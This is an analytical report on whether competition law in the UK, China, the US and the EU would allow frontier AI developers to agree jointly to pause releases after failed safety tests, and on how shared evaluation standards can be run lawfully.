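Ministers can go further than the CMA. Schedule 3, paragraph 7 of the Competition Act lets the Secretary of State exclude by order an agreement, or a category of agreements, from the Chapter I prohibition if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can limit the exclusion to specified circumstances. It can also treat the prohibition as never having applied, which protects companies that acted before the order was made.

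In March 2020, as shoppers emptied their shelves, supermarkets asked whether they could legally cooperate to keep food in supply. Bristows' *COVID-19* (2020) recounts that the government announced a relaxation of competition law on 19 March and that the order came into force on 28 March. A minister signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* and laid it before Parliament on 27 March. It covered agreements going back to 1 March.

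The order listed what grocers could do together, such as share information about stock and shortages, lend one another staff, and coordinate opening hours. They could not share information about costs or prices. The purpose of any agreement had to be to prevent or reduce disruption to supplies, and the companies had to notify the Secretary of State within 14 days of making it. The government had to publish a register of the agreements. Once the disruption was over, the Secretary of State had to end the arrangement with at least 28 days' notice.

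Alongside the groceries order, ministers also made orders for health services and for Solent ferries between the English mainland and the Isle of Wight, according to RPC's *COVID-19* (2020). The health order let public and private providers in England share information about capacity, pool staff and facilities, and divide services among themselves.

These orders are a better precedent for clause 3 than the American pandemic letters, because they permitted some restrictions on supply. Grocers could agree to ration goods, reduce the range on sale and temporarily close stores. The ultimate aim was still to get food to more people, but ministers accepted that competitors might have to sell less of some goods in the short run.

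The government revoked the first groceries order on 8 October 2020. A second took effect on 11 January 2021 and lasted until 29 July, so each was in force for a little over six months. Parliament can annul such an order but does not have to approve it first. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, a record of the second order's progress, shows that a joint committee drew it to the special attention of both Houses. The procedure ended on 22 February, six weeks after the order took effect, by which time a 60-day hold on an AI model that began with the order would be mostly over.

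Ministers have used the power for matters less serious than life and death. In 2021 the Premier League asked for an order so that it could renew its television contracts for three years without inviting bids, citing football's losses in the pandemic. The government agreed, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order*. Since the government accepted lost football revenue as an exceptional and compelling reason, it could surely accept a credible threat to the power grid as one.

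### What an order for clause 3 would have to say

An order for AI could borrow the structure of the groceries order. The Secretary of State would first have to state that there were exceptional and compelling reasons for it. It would then need terms along these lines:

1. Developers of frontier models may agree to delay releasing a model that has failed a specified test, and comparable models.
2. The purpose of the delay must be to prevent or reduce a listed danger to people in the UK, such as help with attacks on critical infrastructure.
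3. The exclusion applies only if the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has confirmed the failure and decided which models are comparable.
4. Developers may tell one another which capability caused the failure and when the hold begins. They may not share prices, costs, customer details or other launch plans.
5. They must notify the Secretary of State within 24 hours, and the government must publish each hold in a register.
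6. A hold ends as soon as the Institute finds that the danger is under control, and after 60 days at the latest. The order expires after six months unless ministers make a new one.

The time limits are much shorter than in 2020 because 14 days to notify would use up almost a quarter of the hold, and 28 days' notice would keep the permission in force for weeks after the danger had passed. The Institute's role answers the objection that three companies would decide for themselves whose models must wait. But the Institute is not a regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses, and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. An exclusion order could not compel the Institute to act or give it access to a model. The order could only withhold protection from developers that went ahead without the Institute.

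Ministers might also need to lift the Act's Chapter II prohibition on abuse of a dominant position, because three developers with most of the market could be jointly dominant. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* lifted both prohibitions. The criminal cartel offence would remain because it is in a different statute, so the developers should still publish the accord in a gazette before they use it.

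The Committee found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. An exclusion order would not give it those powers, but it would let ministers permit, within days, a pause agreed between developers. No minister seems to have proposed an exclusion order for AI.

### Customers' claims and foreign law

Advice from the CMA does not bind the courts. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, set out the consequences of breaking the Chapter I prohibition in a letter to ministers, *CMA Response to DCMS letter re television and advertising markets* (2026). People who think an unlawful agreement has harmed them can claim compensation without any action from the CMA. The agreement is also void, so if one developer released its model early, the others could not enforce the agreed delay against it, and the agreement would not give them the assurance they wanted.

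An exclusion order gives much stronger protection because the Chapter I prohibition no longer applies to the agreement. Customers would have no claim under Chapter I as long as the developers kept to the order's conditions. Customers could still argue that a particular hold fell outside the order, or ask a court to quash the order as unlawful.

Neither protection applies outside the UK. The CMA can promise only that it will not act itself, so foreign authorities could still act. An exclusion order would give developers no defence under EU competition law because it permits a pause without requiring one, which is the reasoning the Court of Justice applied in *Wood Pulp*. Developers could limit the pause to the UK, but a criminal elsewhere could then use the same model against British targets.

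The CMA appears not to have commented publicly on safety agreements between AI developers. Its statement of 24 November 2026 on the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, concerned consumer protection law (CMA (2026)). In its strategy for 2026 to 2029, the CMA promises to enable "legitimate, pro-growth collaboration". Developers could argue that a shared test fits that description because businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. They would find it harder to describe a joint pause as pro-growth.

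## How Chinese law treats joint restraint by AI developers

British ministers could permit a joint pause by order, and Chinese law leaves room for something similar. But Chinese officials usually steer companies through standards, meetings and warnings, and how they treat a joint restraint depends heavily on who designed it. In January 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority, reportedly told six producers of solar-panel material to stop coordinating output and prices. In August the same six signed a joint pledge on prices, which is covered by the same statute as the earlier coordination but was based on an accounting standard written under SAMR's guidance.

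### What Article 17 forbids

China amended its Anti-Monopoly Law in June 2022, effective that August. Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) prohibits several kinds of agreement between competitors, including price-fixing, market division and joint boycotts. Its bans on agreements to limit output or sales, or to restrict "the development of new technologies or products", are more relevant to a pause.

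Article 17 forbids clause 3 of the sample accord whether the clause delays a model's release, which limits sales, or its training, which restricts development. The clause would still be forbidden if the developers kept selling their older models, because SAMR's implementing rules also cover limits on particular models of a product.

The developers might argue instead that a 60-day pause does too little harm to count. The law defines a monopoly agreement as one that eliminates or restricts competition, which gives this argument some support, but not much. Article 18, on agreements between suppliers and their customers, lets companies defend a fixed resale price by proving that it does not restrict competition, but Article 17 contains no such defence. The market-share safe harbours that took effect in February 2026 also cover only agreements between suppliers and customers (Gibson Dunn, *Antitrust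 in China*, 2026). The developers would therefore need the individual exemption in Article 20.

### The exemption in Article 20

Article 20 lists seven grounds for exemption, and the companies must prove that one applies. The ground of technical progress fits poorly with an agreement to delay technology. The ground of unifying product standards to improve quality suits the shared test in clause 1. The best ground for clause 3 is serving public interests "such as energy conservation, environmental protection or disaster and social relief". The words "such as" allow for other public interests, and preventing an attack on a power grid is similar to disaster relief.

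To rely on any of these grounds, the developers must also prove that the agreement will not substantially restrict competition and can benefit consumers. The first requirement looks stricter than its European equivalent, which only forbids companies to eliminate competition. Washing-machine makers with over 95% of the market met the European condition. If three developers with most of the frontier market all withheld their best models for two months, they would find it hard to show that the restriction was insubstantial.

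The consumer condition looks easier to meet, since the statute does not expressly require consumers to gain more than they lose. But SAMR's rules direct officials to consider whether consumers gain in price, quality or variety, and preventing a blackout does not fit any of these very well. The rules also direct officials to consider whether the agreement is necessary for the claimed benefit. The second half of clause 3, which delays rivals' models, would therefore face the same objection as in Europe, that milder measures might be enough.

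China's Supreme People's Court has held that companies claiming an exemption must prove specific and real benefits, and that general conjecture is not enough. The case involved fifteen driving schools in the city of Taizhou that had fixed their fees under a "self-discipline" pact. AI developers would therefore be better placed with test results showing what a model can do than with a general fear of advanced AI.

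Two of the seven grounds require no proof about competition or consumers. One covers agreements that protect legitimate interests in foreign trade and economic cooperation. A Chinese developer might argue that joining an international safety accord protects its access to foreign markets, though this would stretch a provision about trade. The other covers any circumstance set out in a law or in a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet. A State Council regulation could therefore permit joint pauses after failed tests, much as an exclusion order could in the UK, but encouragement from a ministry would not be enough.

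No Chinese scholar appears to have published an analysis of safety pacts between AI developers. The nearest academic work concerns the amended law in general. Han and Li (2022), in *The New Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China*, put the encouragement of innovation first among the eight major changes they examined. Innovation is now one of the law's stated purposes, which gives SAMR an argument against a pause. The purposes also include protecting the interests of consumers and the public, which the developers could cite in reply.

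### Who can be fined

Under Article 56, a company that makes and carries out a monopoly agreement forfeits its unlawful gains and pays a fine of between 1% and 10% of its previous year's turnover. If it signed the agreement but never carried it out, the maximum fine is 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. SAMR could find that developers began carrying out the accord when they ran the first shared test, so the larger fine could apply even if their models always passed.

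Regulators can fine individual executives up to 1 million yuan. Gibson Dunn reports that the Shanghai authority first used this power in March 2025, when it fined a pharmaceutical executive 500,000 yuan.

An independent evaluator would make a pause more defensible elsewhere, but in China the evaluator could itself be penalised. Article 19 forbids anyone in business to organise a monopoly agreement between other companies or give it "substantive assistance". In 2025 the Tianjin authority fined one man 5 million yuan for organising a pact between four makers of a drug ingredient, although he was not a party to it. An evaluator that told three developers when to stop selling would run a similar risk if clause 3 did not qualify for an exemption. An evaluator that only published test results would be much safer.

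Article 14 requires trade associations to strengthen self-regulation in their industries, while Article 21 forbids them to organise companies into monopolistic practices. An association that breaks Article 21 can be fined up to 3 million yuan and, in serious cases, can lose its registration. In January 2026, SAMR showed the solar industry how it distinguishes permitted self-regulation from a cartel.

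### The warning to the polysilicon makers

By the end of 2025, Chinese factories could produce more than 3.5 million tonnes a year of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, while world demand was 1.3 to 1.5 million tonnes, according to China Energy News (2026). The six largest producers planned to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle roughly a third of national capacity, and set up a company to do this in December. The company's shareholders also intended to meet to agree on a price range and inventory targets, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon industry creates new "inventory platform" with RMB3 billion capital*.

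The producers had reason to expect official sympathy. Since 2024 China's leaders have campaigned against "involution", their term for competition so intense that companies exhaust themselves without getting ahead. At a State Council press conference in February 2026, the deputy head of SAMR, one of the agencies running the campaign, said cost investigations, price inspections and talks with leading companies had eased price wars in 2025.

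SAMR nevertheless summoned the producers and their trade association to a closed meeting in Beijing on 6 January. According to pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026), SAMR objected that the producers had jointly controlled output and sales since July 2025 in the name of "self-discipline", and had divided the market according to how much capital each contributed. It prohibited them from agreeing on capacity, output, sales or prices, and from exchanging price or production information. The companies had until 20 January to submit written plans for correcting these practices.

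These details come from leaked minutes and industry sources. OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* noted that officials had not confirmed the meeting or its conclusions, though several sources said it took place. OPIS dated the meeting to Thursday 8 January, probably because the minutes leaked that day. pv magazine and SolarQuarter's *China's Polysilicon Market Shaken As Leaked Regulatory Meeting Triggers Sharp Futures Drop* (2026) give 6 January. The reports describe a warning and an order to make corrections, with the threat of a formal investigation later. None mentions a fine. Some headlines said SAMR had halted or struck down the plan. The effect was much the same, since the association suspended its monthly coordination meetings and the plan had not resumed by the end of the month.

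SAMR had received complaints that "self-discipline" was a cover for coordinated price increases, according to Trivium China's *Regulators strike down solar industry consolidation efforts* (2026). Industry insiders told The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news outlet, that some complaints came from companies further down the supply chain and others from traders who had lost money on polysilicon futures. The buyers had good reason to complain, because the polysilicon price had risen from 34,400 yuan a tonne in July 2025 to 53,200 in September. Trivium China thought the intervention cast doubt on the credibility of the whole campaign against involution, since the industry needed higher prices to rebalance.

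Clause 3 resembles what SAMR prohibited, because competitors would jointly decide how much of their product reaches the market. Unlike the polysilicon makers, who wanted higher prices, the developers want safer models, which would matter under Article 20. But the January episode suggests that companies cannot rely on a general government policy to excuse an output restriction they designed themselves.

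### A second pledge, with official help

By late July the price had fallen back to about 32,000 yuan a tonne, below most producers' full cost. On 6 August the six producers and two others pledged not to sell below that cost. They also promised to report one another's suspected violations and to retire plants that did not meet efficiency requirements. The eight held more than 90% of effective national capacity, according to pv magazine's *Chinese polysilicon majors pledge to end loss-making sales* (2026).

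SAMR and the industry ministry guided the trade association as it wrote the standard for calculating costs, which appeared on 27 July. Four days later, SAMR met 27 solar companies and told them to improve their cost accounting and check their own pricing, according to TaiyangNews' *Chinese Regulator Issues Guidance Against 'Predatory' PV Pricing* (2026).

The new pledge revived the accusation of monopoly. One signatory told National Business Daily (2026) that the pledge was not a "price alliance", because each factory's minimum price followed from its own costs. But competitors who promise one another to respect a minimum have still made an agreement about prices, even if the minimum differs from factory to factory. Even so, SAMR is not known to have objected, and the pledge cites SAMR's guidance against selling below cost.

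The pledge also did not restrict output. A source quoted in OPIS's *China's Polysilicon Giants Commit to Full-Cost Pricing in Government-Backed Compliance Drive* said that, unlike earlier efforts, the pledge did not mention coordinating how fully factories ran. Leading producers might even make more, since running a factory closer to capacity lowers its cost per tonne and so its minimum price.

The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be an official safety test that each company applied to its own models before deciding for itself what to release. Clause 3 is closer to the January arrangement because one company's failure limits what another may sell.

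Official approval of this kind is useful but unreliable. It is not an exemption under Article 20, and Article 60 makes companies liable to anyone who suffers a loss from their monopolistic practices. Article 44 also forbids government bodies to force companies to engage in such practices. Slaughter and May observe that much of the law remains open to interpretation, so companies have to follow enforcement practice, which may change. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) that wide official discretion and weak judicial oversight give bureaucratic priorities unusual influence over Chinese antitrust cases. The polysilicon makers' experience in 2026 fits that argument.

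### The safety commitments of Chinese developers

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-controlled, signed too.

The companies made six commitments:

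1. appoint someone to lead on safety, form a specialist team and set risk baselines
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including with red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking a system
3. protect training data and users' data
4. secure the hardware and software on which their models run, and prepare for security incidents
5. tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks
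6. research the dangers of frontier applications, such as AI agents, and share the findings publicly

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, and several partners published an expanded framework that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The Academy (2025) said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice.

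No competition authority is known to have objected, and the terms of the text explain why. Each company promises to manage its own models. They don't agree to a common pass mark, a release date or a halt, and no company has to act because a rival's model has failed. The promised research is for everyone, which makes it less suspicious than a private exchange between competitors. Article 14 also encourages this kind of self-regulation. However, SAMR's silence doesn't amount to clearance, and it doesn't show how SAMR would react if the companies added a pause.

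The Chinese companies do not seem to have been moving toward a coordinated pause either. Singer (2025) compared their commitments with those that mostly Western developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The Seoul signatories agreed to define red lines and plan what to do if a model crosses them, but the Chinese commitments do not focus on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. If so, it would have been even less receptive to a coordinated pause.

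The government connection gives the commitments more weight than a purely private pledge would have. The industry ministry guides the Alliance, and the Academy is part of the ministry. Singer points out that an earlier Alliance pledge helped form the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A safety pledge made as self-discipline may therefore become a legal duty.

### How the state could arrange a pause

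Chinese officials already control the release of many models. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the government, in a process that "resembles a licensing regime", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. By the end of 2024 the government had registered 302 systems. The registration tests focus more on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns than on catastrophic misuse, but officials could also test whether a model helps with cyberattacks and refuse to register one that fails. This would delay the model's release without any agreement between competitors.

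A state-led pause would therefore avoid the hardest question under Article 17. The public would still have reason for concern, because officials could favour a national champion or use safety as a pretext to control speech. As elsewhere, the ban on restrictive agreements would still apply if companies privately agreed to extend the pause.

Developers who preferred to design their own pause would have no formal way to clear it in advance. The Anti-Monopoly Law requires companies to notify large mergers but has no such procedure for agreements between competitors. The developers could consult SAMR informally, ideally with the industry ministry's support, and submit the text before anyone signed it. The polysilicon makers' experience shows the value of asking early. SAMR intervened less than a month after they registered their company, but about six months after the coordination it objected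 to began.

Developers would have fewer options once an investigation began. Article 53 lets SAMR suspend a case when a company promises to remove the harm, but SAMR's rules do not allow this for agreements that limit output. A company that reports its own agreement and supplies important evidence may receive a reduced fine or none.

Merger review could clear part of a safety agreement. Developers that created a jointly controlled testing laboratory might have to notify it as a merger if their sales in China were large enough. SAMR would then give them a formal decision, often within 30 days. Article 34 lets SAMR approve a merger that harms competition if it serves the public interest, without the separate proof of consumer benefit required under Article 20. But approval of the laboratory would not cover a promise to withhold models that failed its tests. SAMR may also suspect that the laboratory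 would help its owners coordinate. In January 2026 it prohibited a joint venture between bottled-gas suppliers in the city of Foshan, partly because their market was already prone to coordination.

### Pacts between American developers

Article 2 of the Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China's domestic market. The case against a pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be weak, because they do not generally offer their chatbots in mainland China. Chinese customers would lose little, and Chinese developers would gain time to catch up. China's market regulator, SAMR, would have a stronger case if the pause delayed products that Chinese companies could buy, or if a Chinese developer joined it.

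An agreement against Chinese companies would be riskier. Suppose the three American developers agreed to refuse access to every Chinese-owned business so that none could copy their models. SAMR could call that a joint boycott under Article 17 and argue that Chinese software companies had lost an important supplier. The developers could reply that each already refused such customers for its own reasons, so the agreement changed nothing. They would have a better answer if American law required the refusal, because then they would have had no need to agree on it.

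SAMR's merger decisions show how important it considers supply to Chinese customers. When it approved a lithium joint venture between two Chilean mining companies in November 2025, it barred them for ten years from refusing, restricting or delaying supplies to Chinese customers, according to Gibson Dunn. It also required Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, to keep supplying Chinese customers after buying a competitor, Ansys. These were merger conditions, so they do not establish how SAMR would treat a safety pact. But Slaughter and May report that antitrust investigations involving foreign companies have become more prominent and had more practical effect.

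Google has offices in China and sells advertising to Chinese exporters, so SAMR could put pressure on it more easily than on Anthropic. SAMR would find it harder to challenge developers for excluding Chinese companies from a shared safety test than for cutting off their supply. If the exclusion made them lose customers only in Europe, for example, Article 2 would not apply unless competition inside China also suffered.

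## Shared evaluation standards: when common tests are lawful

A developer shut out of a shared safety test may lose customers even if its model is safe. Competition authorities still tolerate most joint standards because customers usually gain from them. When a hospital can compare two AI models on the same test, for example, the developers have a stronger reason to compete on safety.

Governments also depend on privately written standards. Baron and Larouche (2019) found in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development* that US federal regulations incorporated at least 11,276 standards from organisations accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It would be hard for a legal system to rely on so many private standards while treating every standards committee as a cartel.

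According to an FTC speech, most American antitrust cases about standards involve quality or safety standards that companies allegedly used to restrict competition. Interested companies may take control of the standard-setting process, the standards body may shut out rivals, or companies may agree to boycott anything that fails the standard.

### How companies captured two safety codes

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that included a time delay.

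A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. The chairman prepared the answer, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and ASME sent it on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

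In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name. ASME was a non-profit and had gained nothing, but the Court thought ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. The case settled for $4.75 million.

In the Hydrolevel case, a biased interpretation of ASME's code harmed a competitor without any change to the code itself. An AI evaluation body will constantly face similar questions of interpretation, such as whether a new kind of safeguard satisfies an old requirement. If an employee of a leading developer answers them, the body runs the same risk of antitrust liability as ASME did.

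The steel industry instead blocked a rival product by controlling a vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel tubing for the wiring inside walls, and a company called Indian Head wanted it to approve plastic tubing too. One of the Association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, and its allies packed the meeting with 230 new members, according to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries. The proposal lost by four votes.

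In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the National Fire Protection Association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. Allied Tube had followed the letter of the Association's rules, but it was still liable because the rules lacked adequate safeguards against biased members. The jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before tripling, according to the federal appeals court in New York.

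American officials still worry that companies will capture standards bodies. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office told a court that the danger is greatest when large companies with market power control a body whose standards they use in their own products, according to MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025). Three frontier developers that write the test for their own models fit that description.

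### Shutting out rivals and boycotting what fails

A standards body can also do harm by refusing to test a product. The U.S. Department of Justice (1970) sued ASME and a body of boiler inspectors, alleging that their rules kept foreign-made boilers out of the United States. ASME settled two years later and agreed to open its certification to foreign manufacturers. AI developers that wanted to keep Chinese models out of a shared test would need a better reason than nationality. If they feared that a foreign developer would learn the test questions, an independent laboratory could run the test without revealing them.

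The most serious danger is an agreement among competitors to punish products that fail a common test. In the 1950s a small company twice submitted its ceramic gas burner for heating houses to the American Gas Association for a seal of approval. The Association, whose members included rival burner makers, refused both times. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that rivals influenced the tests, and that gas utilities belonging to the Association would not supply gas for unapproved burners.

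The lower courts dismissed Radiant Burners' case because the company had not shown any harm to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). It said that the company could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers could not buy gas for them. Such a joint refusal was unlawful by its nature, so the company had to prove that the refusal had happened but not that it caused wider harm.

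In 1985 the Court narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, mainly to cases in which the companies have market power or control something that rivals need. The rule would probably still cover the gas utilities, and it might cover cloud companies too, because an AI model needs computing power much as a burner needs gas. Felstead lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the three largest cloud providers. Any of the three could decide by itself not to host models that fail a safety test, but if they agreed with each other not to host them, a small developer could bring much the same case as the burner company.

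### The dispute over testing cybersecurity products

The closest precedent for AI evaluation is a dispute over testing cybersecurity software. NSS Labs tested this software and sold reports comparing the products. Most vendors belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), where they could outvote the testing companies. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a standard requiring testers to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs refused to follow it because it would let vendors prepare their products for the test.

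Symantec, one of the vendors, told the other members that it would not deal with testers that ignored the standard. NSS Labs sued, alleging that the vendors had agreed on a boycott. In August 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where *Buist v. Anthropic* is now pending, dismissed the claims in its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*. AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard, and another defendant, ESET, had voted against it. The judge found no case applying the per se rule to this kind of standard-setting. According to Baron and Larouche, NSS Labs also failed to show that the standard cut it off from a market. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the suit.

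Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, advises standards bodies to state clearly in each standard that it is voluntary and explain how it helps competition. The advice is sound, but the court did not approve joint refusals to deal. Symantec did not contest the conspiracy allegations at that stage, so the judge did not have to decide whether the vendors had agreed on a boycott.

NSS Labs' complaint also describes a risk that AI developers could easily create by accident. They might agree that outside evaluators must give notice before testing a model, or must let developers comment before the evaluators publish their results. Either condition could be reasonable if one company set it alone, but if all the leading developers insist on the same conditions, evaluators can no longer find a developer that accepts stricter scrutiny.

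### What the 2004 Act protects

AMTSO also relied on the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which gives qualifying standards bodies the same protection as joint research ventures. Courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and bodies that have notified the government do not face triple damages. The protection covers writing and interpreting a standard and testing whether products meet it, but not setting prices or dividing markets.

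The Act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body. As the FTC explained when the Act became law, the term "standards development organization" excludes the body's participants. Suppose a court found that a biased AI test had cost customers $100 million. A qualifying body that had notified the government would owe $100 million, but the developers on its committee, which have more money to lose, could owe $300 million.

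Many bodies do not qualify either, because the Act requires openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed in the NSS Labs case, argued that AMTSO might fail the balance requirement because vendors dominated it, and that AMTSO should have to prove that it qualified. The court decided the case on other grounds and left both points open. Schwabe complains that the Act will be of little use if a body has to prove its case at trial. That is a fair complaint, but a body run by one side of an industry is a poor candidate for protection.

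Lawyers disagree about how to achieve balance. ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products, requires a committee to have at least as many users, consumers and independent members, combined, as producers before it votes. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, doubts that such quotas work, partly because small groups of industry experts do much of the drafting beforehand. Baron and Larouche agree with the Department that a body must earn the Act's protection, but think the Department read the requirement too narrowly. In their view, a body should actively seek balanced representation and can do so in several ways.

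An AI evaluation body made up only of frontier developers would fail under any of these views. Its voting members would also have to include AI buyers, people who study AI's dangers, and smaller developers. Even then its protection would be limited. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told another court that professional bodies that set standards have no blanket exemption from section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation.

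### The letters to VITA and IEEE

A standards body can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its rules. The Department issued letters on patent rules to VITA, a trade association for computer hardware standards, in October 2006 and to IEEE, the engineering body, in April 2007. Once an industry has built its products around a standard that needs a patented technology, the patent's owner can demand a much higher price.

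VITA wanted to require members to declare their relevant patents and maximum royalties before the vote on a standard. IEEE's rules invited such declarations but did not require them. The US Department of Justice did not intend to challenge either policy. Members could compare the cost of rival technologies while they still had a choice, and VITA did not allow them to negotiate royalties as a group.

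An AI evaluation body could likewise submit its governing rules to the Department before writing any tests. The Department could consider who votes, who interprets the standard, how developers appeal, and how the body updates the test. It would be much less willing to say what score on a test of virus-making knowledge is safe enough, because it has no expertise in that.

A rule can remain in dispute after the Department approves it. In a 2015 letter to IEEE, the Department approved changes to IEEE's rules on what counts as a reasonable royalty, but it revised its view in 2020. Contreras recounts that companies which earn much of their revenue from patents complained that they were poorly represented on the committee that drafted the changes. A rule on whether open-weight models can pass a safety test would favour some developers over others and could prove just as contentious.

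### The European conditions

In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission says that a standard will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

1. any interested competitor can take part in setting it
2. the procedure for adopting it is transparent
3. nobody has to comply with it
4. anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A standard that misses one of these conditions is not automatically unlawful, but the Commission will look at its effects. The guidelines also accept that a smaller group may sometimes need to do the early work, for instance to move quickly, provided other companies can take part in the important stages.

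*IAZ v Commission* (1983) concerned unfair access to a safety test in Belgium. To protect drinking water, Belgian water companies checked that washing machines and dishwashers carried a label showing that they met safety standards. A trade association issued the labels only to manufacturers and official importers, so independent importers could not easily sell identical machines bought more cheaply abroad. The Court of Justice held that the arrangement restricted competition by object, even though it also served public health.

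A Dutch certification scheme for mobile cranes broke EU competition law because it barred certified companies from hiring cranes from uncertified ones and did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems. The Commission fined its organisers in 1995, and the EU's lower court upheld the finding of an infringement. AI developers could face similar legal risk if they promised to buy models and services only from companies that had passed their test.

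The Commission is more flexible about sustainability standards, which may bind the companies that sign up. Participation must be open, outsiders must remain free to ignore the standard, and signatories must be free to exceed it. Everyone must have fair access to the result, and the companies may exchange only the sensitive information needed for the standard. The standard must also meet one of two conditions: it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the signatories hold no more than 20% of any affected market. Three frontier developers exceed that share, but a test that costs little per customer could meet the first condition, if the Commission accepted AI safety as a sustainability aim.

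In the UK, the CMA's 2023 guidance on horizontal agreements sets essentially the same conditions, though UK courts need not follow new EU judgments on them. In China, a shared test could qualify for exemption as a unified product standard. However, the Standardization Law forbids using standards to restrict competition, and SAMR oversees both standards and competition.

### Who could run an AI test

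The Frontier Model Forum has the technical knowledge to design common tests, since its members build most of the leading models. It also funds independent safety research and has an arrangement for members to share information. But it admits only companies that develop frontier models, so it lacks the openness that the EU conditions require and the balance that the 2004 Act requires. It could reasonably draft a test, but another body should adopt and interpret it.

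MLCommons, a consortium that measures the performance of AI systems, is a better candidate. Its members include chip makers, universities and start-ups as well as large developers. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how they respond to dangerous requests in twelve categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons publishes the grades, but developers don't have to withdraw a chatbot that gets a bad one. Before relying on the 2004 Act, MLCommons would still need to check that its voting and appeals rules meet the Act's requirements.

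The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have procedures that fit competition law well. National delegations vote on their standards, and EU law requires them to encourage small businesses and consumer groups to take part. They are writing standards to support the AI Act. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty, but may show compliance in another way. However, consensus among many countries takes years, and a frontier test may become outdated in months. Their work has also focused more on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, than on frontier models.

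Tests designed by government institutes avoid much of the competition problem. If the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation designs a test and invites every developer to take it, the developers have made no agreement with each other. Competition law would apply if they then agreed among themselves to release only models that met the government's pass mark.

Brookings proposed that industry write enforceable standards under government supervision. One of its models is the North American electricity industry, where an industry-led organisation develops rules to prevent blackouts and a federal regulator oversees the organisation. A similar arrangement for AI would let developers contribute their expertise lawfully and let the state enforce the standards, but Congress would probably have to give the regulator its powers first.

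### Whether small and open-weight developers can pass

Opening shared evaluations to every developer does little for companies that lack the money or staff to take part. Some AI evaluations take weeks of expert work and a lot of computing power, and monthly committee meetings take up engineers whom a start-up cannot spare. Contreras notes that standards bodies have long struggled to involve groups with little money or expertise. Felstead suggests that developers could pool computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller labs. Fees that rise with a developer's revenue would also help, as would a cheap first test to exempt plainly weak models from the expensive ones.

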